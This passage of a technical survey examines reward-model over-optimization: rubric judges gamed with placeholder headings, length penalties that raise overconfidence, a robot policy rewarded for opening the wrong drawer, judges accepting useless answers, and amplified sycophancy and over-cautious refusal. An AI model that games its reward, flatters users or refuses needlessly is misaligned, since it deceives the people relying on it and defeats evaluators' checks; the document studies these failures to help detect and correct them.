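Only five of the experiment's runs involved a mismatch, and nobody has isolated its cause. The PPO figures also come from the best point in each training run, so they don't show any later decline. Two reward models with the same peak could differ greatly in how quickly the policy deteriorates afterwards. A high rank also offers little protection against a determined search, since the reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers ranked first on this same benchmark.

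### The same curve with rubrics

By 2026 many developers were training policies on open-ended tasks with rubrics like those that Dai and colleagues repaired. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the AI judge marks as met. Rubrics are easier to inspect than a network's weights because developers can read the criteria. But Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that policies still over-optimize rubrics.

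In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate medical benchmark and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

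A stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift the judge's curve up or down but wouldn't make it fall while the other curve rises. However, they can't rule out errors that change as the policy changes. The answers support the stronger judge's scores. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" but add little content.

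Their remedy is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Dropping about half of the criteria reduced the fall in the science run from 21.5 to 16.4 points. The training scores barely registered the benefit. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the science results were:

| Training method | Score in training | Stronger judge's score on new questions |
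|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 94.8 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria dropped | 95.7 | 57.4 |

Comparing only the training scores would have shown a difference of less than one point. Each condition had a single run, but dropping criteria also helped in most runs with smaller models.

### Retraining on the new policy's outputs

Developers need not keep the same reward model throughout. They can collect judgements on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold score rises by an extra

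β × d × log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances can be summed. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so each new batch of labels adds less than the one before. Retraining leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't remove the losses due to ordinary noise.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds with a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. With the first reward model, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

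Reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so the improvement came partly from labeling the policy's current responses, not just from having more data. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better still. This is good evidence for retraining, although the labels came from a reward model rather than from people, who are slower and less consistent.

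The cost is substantial. Besides new labels, each round needs another training run for both models. Adding labels without new rounds is an inefficient alternative. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If labels are the limiting factor, doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 improves performance by less than 4%, and a 10% improvement takes about 69,000.

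Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider full retraining at every step too compute-intensive, so they feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update a small part of it after each step, without new labels. This raised the policy's win rate on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 points. But the updates treat the response with the highest reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. If the policy has found an overrated response, such an update would tend to reinforce the error, and correcting it requires a judgement from outside the reward model.

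Even with good labels, the correction comes only after a policy has started to produce the overrated response. In an experiment, developers can discard the damaged policy, and Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting from the reference policy in each round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting doesn't undo the harm if a policy has already acted on the flaw outside the laboratory, as in the case that worried Jenner most.

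The final policy also remains unchecked unless developers label its outputs separately. No matter how many rounds they run, the last policy trains against a reward model trained on earlier policies' responses. In all four rounds, Wolf and colleagues saw the proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

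## A length penalty that passes its audit and harms the policy

Collecting new labels after every round of training is slow, so developers often correct a known bias directly. If a reward model favours long answers, for example, they can subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such a correction can look successful and still leave the policy worse off. They call it reward bias substitution when correcting for one spurious feature pushes the policy toward another, with no gain in true reward.

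### Shorter answers and more mistakes

In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. The training reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, a 250-token answer must outscore a 150-token one by more than 8 points to earn a higher reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, drew four responses to each prompt and reinforced those whose reward was above the group's average. Lamparth and colleagues set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and trained with four random seeds for each value, 12 runs in total.

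They then tested the policies on two sets of 1,000 questions, one from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and one from TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions. On TriviaQA, the model answered in its own words and stated how likely it was to be right. Another language model judged whether these answers were correct.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
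| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With λ = 8, the policy got many more TriviaQA questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lost accuracy. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this, because responses got shorter and MMLU accuracy didn't fall.

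Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies with λ = 0, which removes the length penalty, using the same reward model, prompts and number of training steps. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed almost exactly where they had started in these runs, so the penalty must have caused the damage in the others. Comparing only the penalized policies with the original model could not have ruled out reinforcement learning itself as the cause.

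The control doesn't show how the penalty did the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think it discouraged hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" take up tokens, and reward models tend to score confident responses higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports biases involving length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence in five strong reward models. Dropping hedges could therefore raise a policy's reward both by shortening its responses and by making them sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the trained policies' responses, but they suggest doing so by comparing responses to the same prompt while holding length fixed.

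Length pressure can also reduce accuracy when no reward model is involved. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often makes reasoning models worse. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy did not consistently rise or fall as outputs got longer. If the second explanation is right, the TriviaQA result is mainly overcorrection, with a small rise in confidence.

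The harm also depends on the size of the penalty. Training without it lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped training responses at 256 tokens. With λ = 4, length returned to about its starting value, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the margin of error. The clear harm appeared with λ = 8, which made responses shorter than the original model's. Results also varied between runs, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 was 0.29 to 0.52.

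The reward model had other weaknesses for a policy to exploit. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model from the same Skywork series often wrongly favours responses with redundant spaces or invented content. Sycophancy was another possible weakness. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy in the experiment, measured as the share of right answers the policy abandoned, did not change significantly.

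### Why the audit of length passes

Many corrections start by estimating how strongly the reward model depends on the unwanted feature. Lamparth and colleagues define this dependence, which they call linear reliance, as

g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

where φ is a list of features such as length and confidence, r is the reward model's score, and E is the average over the audit distribution. The result g has one number for each feature. These are the coefficients from an ordinary linear regression (without an intercept) of the score on the features.

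The simplest correction subtracts the estimated contribution of length. Suppose the regression splits the score into

r = 3 × length + 2 × confidence + remainder

with the remainder uncorrelated with both features in the audit data. Subtracting 3 × length leaves

r′ = 0 × length + 2 × confidence + remainder

Repeating the regression on the same data will give a coefficient of exactly 0 for length and an unchanged 2 for confidence. This follows from the algebra, so the corrected reward passes the length audit whether the correction improves the policy, harms it or has no effect. The GRPO experiment used a penalty of the same form, but with λ fixed in advance instead of estimated.

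A reward feature can still cause problems under optimization after its length bias has been corrected. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a score from a frozen network as the reward and subtracted a curve meant to remove the score's length bias. As the correction increased from none to full over four settings, the change in response length went from −35.2% to −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The policy exploited a preference for short responses without correction and a preference for long ones with full correction. Neither change in length made the answers more correct.

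### Four outcomes behind the same audit scores

The audit of length is a weak test, but an auditor could add more features, more data or even the true reward of every audited response. Lamparth and colleagues prove that none of this is enough in general. They compare the policy optimized against the corrected reward with the policy optimized against the original reward, and distinguish four main outcomes:

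- Success: the true reward rises, and no other spurious feature shifts.
- Contaminated success: the true reward rises, but another spurious feature shifts.
- Bias substitution: another spurious feature shifts, and the true reward falls or stays the same.
- Overcorrection: the true reward falls, and no other spurious feature shifts.

Their theorem holds the audit data, the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the KL penalty fixed, and gives four reference policies, one for each outcome. Every score calculated from the audit data, including ranking accuracy, the regression coefficients and distances such as EPIC, is the same in all four cases. The theorem covers every possible audit score, but only for the question of whether a correction worked, whereas Fluri and colleagues showed that low average error can't guarantee low regret.

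A small example based on their proof shows how this happens. Suppose there are two spurious features, length and confidence, and that the true reward is a response's quality. All three have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they follow bell curves. The original reward model's score is

length + confidence + quality

and the correction removes length, leaving confidence + quality.

In the audit data, the three properties are uncorrelated. The correction improves the reward model by both measures, reducing its reliance on length from 1 to 0 and raising its accuracy at ranking pairs by quality from about 70% to 75%.

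The reference policies also produce responses with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each property, but their properties are correlated. When a developer optimizes with a KL penalty, the exponential formula shifts the average of each property j to

(sum over properties k of cₖ × ρⱼₖ) / β

where cₖ is the weight of property k in the reward and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between properties j and k in the reference policy's responses. Rewarding length therefore also moves everything correlated with length. With β = 1, and no correlation between confidence and quality, the results are:

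| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Average confidence, before and after correction | Average true reward, before and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the reference policy's longer responses tend to be less confident and slightly better. Rewarding length had lowered average confidence to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and raised average quality to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Removing that reward removes both effects, so confidence rises and quality falls. Average length falls by 1 in every row, so measuring the length of the optimized policies' responses would not distinguish the outcomes either.

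The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls in the second and third rows. Lamparth and colleagues count a shift in either direction, so a correction that raises the true reward and makes the policy less wordy and less overconfident is a contaminated success by their definition, although a developer might welcome both changes.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) provides experimental evidence that the same reward can affect different models very differently. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right for every question, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by always choosing A. After training, some models almost always chose A, while others, including larger Qwen2.5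 models, remained accurate when the correct option varied. Size alone did not explain the difference, and the researchers concluded that accuracy before training could not predict it.

### When the audit sample comes from the reference policy

The theorem depends on all four reference policies in its proof differing from the audit distribution. If developers audit responses from their own reference policy and know β, they can estimate the outcome without training. They weight each audited response by exp(r/β), once with the original reward as r and once with the corrected one, and compare the weighted averages of true reward and confidence. This requires knowing the true reward of the audited responses, and it evaluates the policy that perfect optimization would produce.

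The method works only if the sample contains the responses that the optimized policy would favour. In the example above, with the corrected reward and β = 1, 10,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 1,350 ordinary ones. With β = 0.5, they are only as informative as three or four, because a few high-scoring responses receive nearly all the weight.

Benchmarks such as RewardBench are further from this favourable case, since their responses don't come from each developer's own reference policy.

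Ranking accuracy also fails to detect changes in the scale of the reward, even when the reference policy is fixed. Multiplying every score by 2 doesn't change any ranking, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Corrections often change the scale by accident. In the example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the scores in the audit data from 1.73 to 1.41. Using the corrected reward without rescaling it to the original standard deviation is equivalent to rescaling it and raising β by 22%. A policy might then look less biased partly because the reward has less influence on it.

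### What evaluation on optimized outputs requires

A matching positive theorem establishes that two kinds of measurement are enough to identify the outcome. Developers optimize one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected reward, then measure:

1. the difference in average true reward between the two policies' outputs;
2. the difference in the average of every spurious feature that the correction did not target.

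The proof is short because these differences define the four outcomes. In the third row of the table, for example, true reward falls by 0.25 and confidence rises by 0.5, so the outcome is bias substitution. Both measurements are needed, because a higher win rate can occur with either success or contaminated success, and stable confidence can occur with either success or overcorrection.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also advise repeating the test with two reference policies from different model families and reporting the standard deviation of the reward scores before and after the correction.

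If the true reward falls, developers can try applying only part of the correction. An improvement at half strength, for example, would suggest that the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction may have removed something useful, as when longer answers are more complete.

This is more work than running a benchmark. Two rewards and two reference policies require four optimized policies, and repeating each with four seeds takes 16 runs. This is practical at the scale of the GRPO experiment, for which Lamparth and colleagues needed only a single GPU, but testing large models would take far more compute.

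Measuring the true reward is harder because it requires human ratings, verified answers or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's errors. In the GRPO experiment, MMLU would have been a poor substitute because its scores didn't reflect the harm at all.

Measurements also contain noise, so no difference will be exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues treat a difference as zero if it falls within its margin of error. In a small experiment the margins are wide, and a real shift in a feature may fall within them. A developer who wants to claim success therefore needs enough runs to detect a shift that would matter.

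*BiasReducer* (2026) comes close to meeting these requirements. It edited a reward model to reduce its biases, then used the edited model for best-of-N and GRPO with one Qwen and one Llama policy. Compared with the original reward model, the edited one reduced verbosity and sycophancy while preserving response quality. Correcting a reward model can therefore work under optimization, at least for the features measured.

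### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two existing corrections for length bias. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and reward across many responses and subtracts the curve from the scores. The second, from Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long responses from short ones to the same prompt, then removes it.

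For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked the best. The prompts were 512 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and 807 mathematics problems from GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward, measured across all responses, from 0.316 to 0.037. By this measure, calibration almost removed the length bias.

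Best-of-N, however, compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose two responses to an easy question have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1 and 2, while two responses to a hard question have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score across all four responses is zero, yet the longer response to each question scores one point higher.

The next table gives the average correlation within prompts on AlpacaEval. It also gives the win rate of responses picked by the corrected reward model against those picked by the original, adjusted for length, so 50% means no difference:

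| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
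| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

All three Skywork models preferred longer responses before calibration and shorter ones after it. Calibration improved the selected responses slightly for two reward models, made them slightly worse for two others, and had no clear effect on the fifth. On the mathematics problems, it lowered the RewardBench 2 model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%, but changed the other models' accuracy by less than one point.

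Removing the direction inside the network worked better, with higher win rates for four of the five reward models. The exception was the RewardBench 2 model, which had a mild preference for shorter responses. The correction nearly eliminated that preference, but the selected responses got worse. The smallest Skywork model had the largest correlation after calibration, yet its win rate rose. So even a correlation measured within prompts doesn't reliably predict whether a correction helps.

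These results don't show that calibration is a bad method. Most of the changes in win rate are small, and Lamparth and colleagues used one untuned setting for every reward model. Huang and colleagues had reported that training policies on calibrated rewards raised their length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer, who helped develop the correction that performed better, also took part in the re-test.

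The re-test also didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so we can't tell substitution from overcorrection where responses got worse, or success from contaminated success where they got better.

### Thirty works without enough evidence

To see how often researchers collect the necessary evidence, Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning:

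| Evidence about the optimized policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but other features were not adequately measured | 12 |
| Effect of the correction on true reward not measured or not isolated | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence of harm came from the re-test. In another example, Bu and colleagues balanced a reward model's training data by length. The resulting policy wrote shorter responses, but an AI judge preferred them in only 25% of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected policy's responses in 45%.

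None of the 30 works reported enough to establish that its correction succeeded. Some tracked length or refusals, but none measured the optimized policy's confidence, the feature that shifted in the GRPO experiment. This doesn't mean the corrections failed. The 12 works in the second row all found improvements, and many of these may be real successes. Most of the 30 works also appeared before anyone proposed this standard of evidence.

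### Existence, frequency and unmeasured features

The impossibility theorem shows that identical audit scores can come with different outcomes, but not how often this happens. Its reference policies are designed to produce one case of each outcome. Audits may predict the outcome well when the audit data resemble the reference policy's responses, and the rank correlations that Wen and colleagues measured suggest that benchmark accuracy is informative about policies. The evidence that substitution occurs in ordinary training comes mainly from the GRPO experiment, which used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

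The positive theorem assumes that developers know which features are spurious. Length often isn't purely spurious, since a longer answer may contain a necessary explanation. If developers treat such a feature as part of quality, a shift in it will not count as substitution. Whether a shift counts as substitution also depends only on averages. If a policy became more confident on questions it got wrong and less confident on those it got right, its average confidence could stay the same.

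A policy can still exploit features that nobody measures. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured. They cite Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of length penalty with a different reward model and reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal, which developers could easily miss if they audited only length, confidence and sycophancy.

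## A robot reward whose flaw was present in the sample

An audit of the initial policy can't show a flaw that appears only after optimization, as the harm from the length penalty did. Other flaws appear often in the policy's behaviour from the start. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot to open a drawer and found that it got better at opening the right drawer but opened the wrong one more often. The usual check of the reward model missed the problem, but 512 runs of the initial policy contained enough information to predict it.

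### The middle drawer

Robometer is a reward model that takes eight frames of video and an instruction and estimates the probability that the robot has completed the task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained it on more than a million recordings. In some training examples, they paired a video with the instruction for a different task and trained the model to give the video no credit. They then tested it on 976 new recordings from three institutions. It did better than competing models at matching videos to instructions and at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

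Luo and colleagues told a simulated robot arm to "open the middle drawer" when the upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a run as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If it didn't, and the upper drawer had opened more than 20 mm further, they counted the run as a wrong-drawer failure. They took these measurements from the simulator, so the outcomes didn't depend on the reward model.

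The policy had first learned from demonstrations. Luo and colleagues trained it further with PPO for 5,040 attempts, using Robometer's final score as the reward. As a control, they started from the same policy and rewarded the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026). Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

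| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure is within its margin of error, so the completion signal raised success without clearly changing the rate of wrong-drawer failures. PPO itself therefore didn't cause the extra wrong-drawer failures. Success rose in every Robometer run, so a developer who tracked only success would have had no reason to stop training.

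Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies' wrong-drawer rates differ by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the size of the effect on real hardware is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

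### What an AUROC of 0.850 concealed

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of a reward model's accuracy. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the initial policy's 512 runs, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

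The first figure is a weighted average over two kinds of failure. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs, so it failed in 82.8%. Wrong-drawer failures made up 14.1/82.8 = 17% of all failures, and the other 83% were mostly runs in which the robot made little progress. Hence

0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × A

where A is the AUROC against the other failures. Solving gives A ≈ 0.91. Robometer was good at telling a success from a run that achieved almost nothing, and such easy comparisons dominated the average.

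The overall AUROC could hardly have revealed the flaw. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had ranked all of them correctly.

A second study, with a different initial policy and drawer layout, was near the bad end of this range. Across all its runs, including those of trained policies, the AUROC against wrong-drawer failures was 0.37, so Robometer usually scored wrong-drawer failures higher than successes. The overall AUROC was still 0.81.

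To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to nearly zero. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while failed runs that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's score depended on the type of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. Testing videos against instructions for other tasks would rarely reveal this flaw, because two randomly chosen tasks usually differ in more than the choice of drawer.

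Liang and colleagues had found a similar fault in a smaller version of RoboReward. It often gave its maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake during training.

### Which outcomes grow

The formula for optimization with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each run by exp(r/β), apart from a constant. Adding up all the runs that share an outcome gives

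new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) for the outcome) / (average of exp(r/β) for all runs)

If optimization is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then simplifies to

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all runs)/β)

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average for all runs. In the drawer task that average was 0.32. With β = 2, for example, the approximation gives:

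| Outcome | Share before | Mean Robometer score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-drawer failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 63.9% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common as other failures become rarer. This can happen even if Robometer scores the right drawer higher than the wrong one, as long as it scores the wrong drawer well above a run that achieves nothing, which is how most of the initial policy's runs ended.

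In the second study, Luo and colleagues compared runs with the same random seed before and after training. Failures of other kinds became successes in 302 cases and wrong-drawer failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had already derived the same condition for language models. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that corrected the mistake and 64 that agreed with the user, the latter by instructing a model to agree. Agreement had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N made a language model more sycophantic as N grew, and on the rest it made the model less sycophantic. An auditor who suspects a particular failure can therefore produce examples of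 it by instructing a model in this way, although their average score may differ from that of natural examples.

### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position and ignored its colour. If training makes the policy favour one position, it stacks the cube there more often and the other cube less often. Wrong-cube stacks therefore trade off against correct stacks, and the rule compares the mean rewards of those two outcomes instead of using the average for all runs.

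Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position. With a decoy of nearly the same red, this effect was larger than the effect of stacking the right cube. With a blue decoy, the cube mattered more than the position. Luo and colleagues fixed a prediction for each of three placements before training:

| Placement | Mean score, wrong cube | Mean score, right cube | Prediction for wrong-cube stacks | Wrong-cube stacks before and after |
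|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cube first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | growth | 20% → 69% |
| Right cube second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | no growth | 18% → 0% |
| Right cube first, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | no growth | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, training on the true outcome removed the wrong-cube stacks, so the reward model had caused the increase. In the other two, using Robometer as the reward raised success to more than 80%.

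A correct prediction depended on the choice of comparison. The average score across all runs was between 0.30 and 0.34 in every placement, and wrong-cube stacks always scored above it. An auditor who applied the drawer version of the rule would therefore have predicted growth in all three placements and been wrong in two. To choose the right comparison, the auditor had to notice that the initial policy selected cubes by position, which was visible in its runs when the cubes swapped places.

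Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies in total, and it correctly predicted growth in five and no growth in four. They made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards. The studies cover only two tasks, and four of them share one initial drawer policy, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent tests.

Even so, no other experiment gives sampled inspection as much support. The auditor needed only 120 to 512 runs of the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, and did not need an optimized policy or specially constructed inputs. Finding the flaw required sorting the failures by kind and comparing average scores, because the same runs had produced the reassuring AUROC of 0.850 when all failures counted as one group.

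The flaw was also easy to sample. At a rate of 14.1%, even 30 runs have a 99% chance of including a wrong-drawer failure.

The check would have worked with real video too. On the physical robot, Robometer gave the initial policy an average score of 0.59 on its wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.10 across all its trials. A person could have sorted the 120 videos by watching them.

### Removing the reward for the wrong drawer

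The rule could also be used to repair the flaw, by lowering the score of wrong-drawer failures below the average. Luo and colleagues did this without retraining Robometer. After each simulated run, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again and had Robometer score the new frames. In the new frames of a wrong-drawer failure, the upper drawer appears not to have moved.

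On the initial policy's runs, this reduced the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The mean score of successes hardly changed. The check therefore predicted no growth in wrong-drawer failures, and in training they rose by only 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1. Training with the simulator's completion signal produced almost the same changes. In the stacking placement that Robometer had exploited, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%, with about the same success rate.

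Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm did not help either. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, so this stricter rule left nearly all of them unrewarded, and training reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair requires a simulator in which developers can reset objects, and it corrects only errors involving objects the instruction doesn't name. For example, it would not correct a reward model that overrated a middle drawer opened only halfway.

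### When averages mislead

When optimization is weak, comparing mean rewards correctly predicts whether a behavior will become more or less common. When it is strong, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a few extreme scores can then reverse the direction. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user's mistake and half correct it. Of the responses that agree, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10, while every correction scores 1. Agreement therefore has the lower mean reward, 0.1 against 1. Weak optimization (β = 10) reduces the share of responses that agree from 50% to 48%, but strong optimization (β = 1) raises it to 99%.

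In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues saw strong optimization reduce the drawer policy's successes. They kept the policy's network fixed and trained only the choice among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which the network turns into movements. In one run with GRPO, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A second run gave similar results. The policy had concentrated on the highest-scoring noise patterns, which mostly led to the wrong drawer.

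The full exponential formula predicted this fall in success. Across 26 settings of this kind, its predictions for wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. But Luo and colleagues had to enter the reward increase that training achieved into the formula, and an auditor wouldn't know that figure before training.

The formula predicted the size of changes less accurately when training updated the whole network. Under Robometer, it predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-drawer failures, and the average rise over eight runs was 10 points. For a reward from a classifier trained to recognize success, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, and the actual gain was 16 points. Reweighting the initial policy's runs can only change how common existing behaviours are, while training can also create new ones.

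### Unnamed and rare failures

The check also requires someone to separate wrong-drawer failures from other failures. Failures as a whole had a mean score of about 0.25, below the overall average of 0.32, so an auditor who sorted runs only into successes and failures would have correctly predicted fewer failures but missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

Looking at the highest-scoring failures is a simple way to find kinds of failure that nobody has listed. In the second drawer study, the 256 runs with the highest Robometer scores included 156 failures, all of them wrong-drawer failures. Most of these runs came from policies that already had some training, but Robometer ranked the initial policy's runs in much the same way.

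Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample of this size. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models that judge mathematics answers and sometimes accept useless ones, such as a single "{". For each known type of useless answer, they multiplied how often the initial policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. A type that makes up 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns more rewards than one that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time. In all 12 of the main runs in which the policy learned to exploit the judge, the type with the highest product was the first to take hold. The type with the highest acceptance rate was first in only 6 of them.

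This fits the earlier approximation, in which an outcome's share changes by its old share times its reward advantage, divided by β. Lyu and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts the judge's average acceptance rate, which makes it proportional to that expression. This version also picked the right type in all 12 runs, and it better separated the types the policy exploited from those it didn't.

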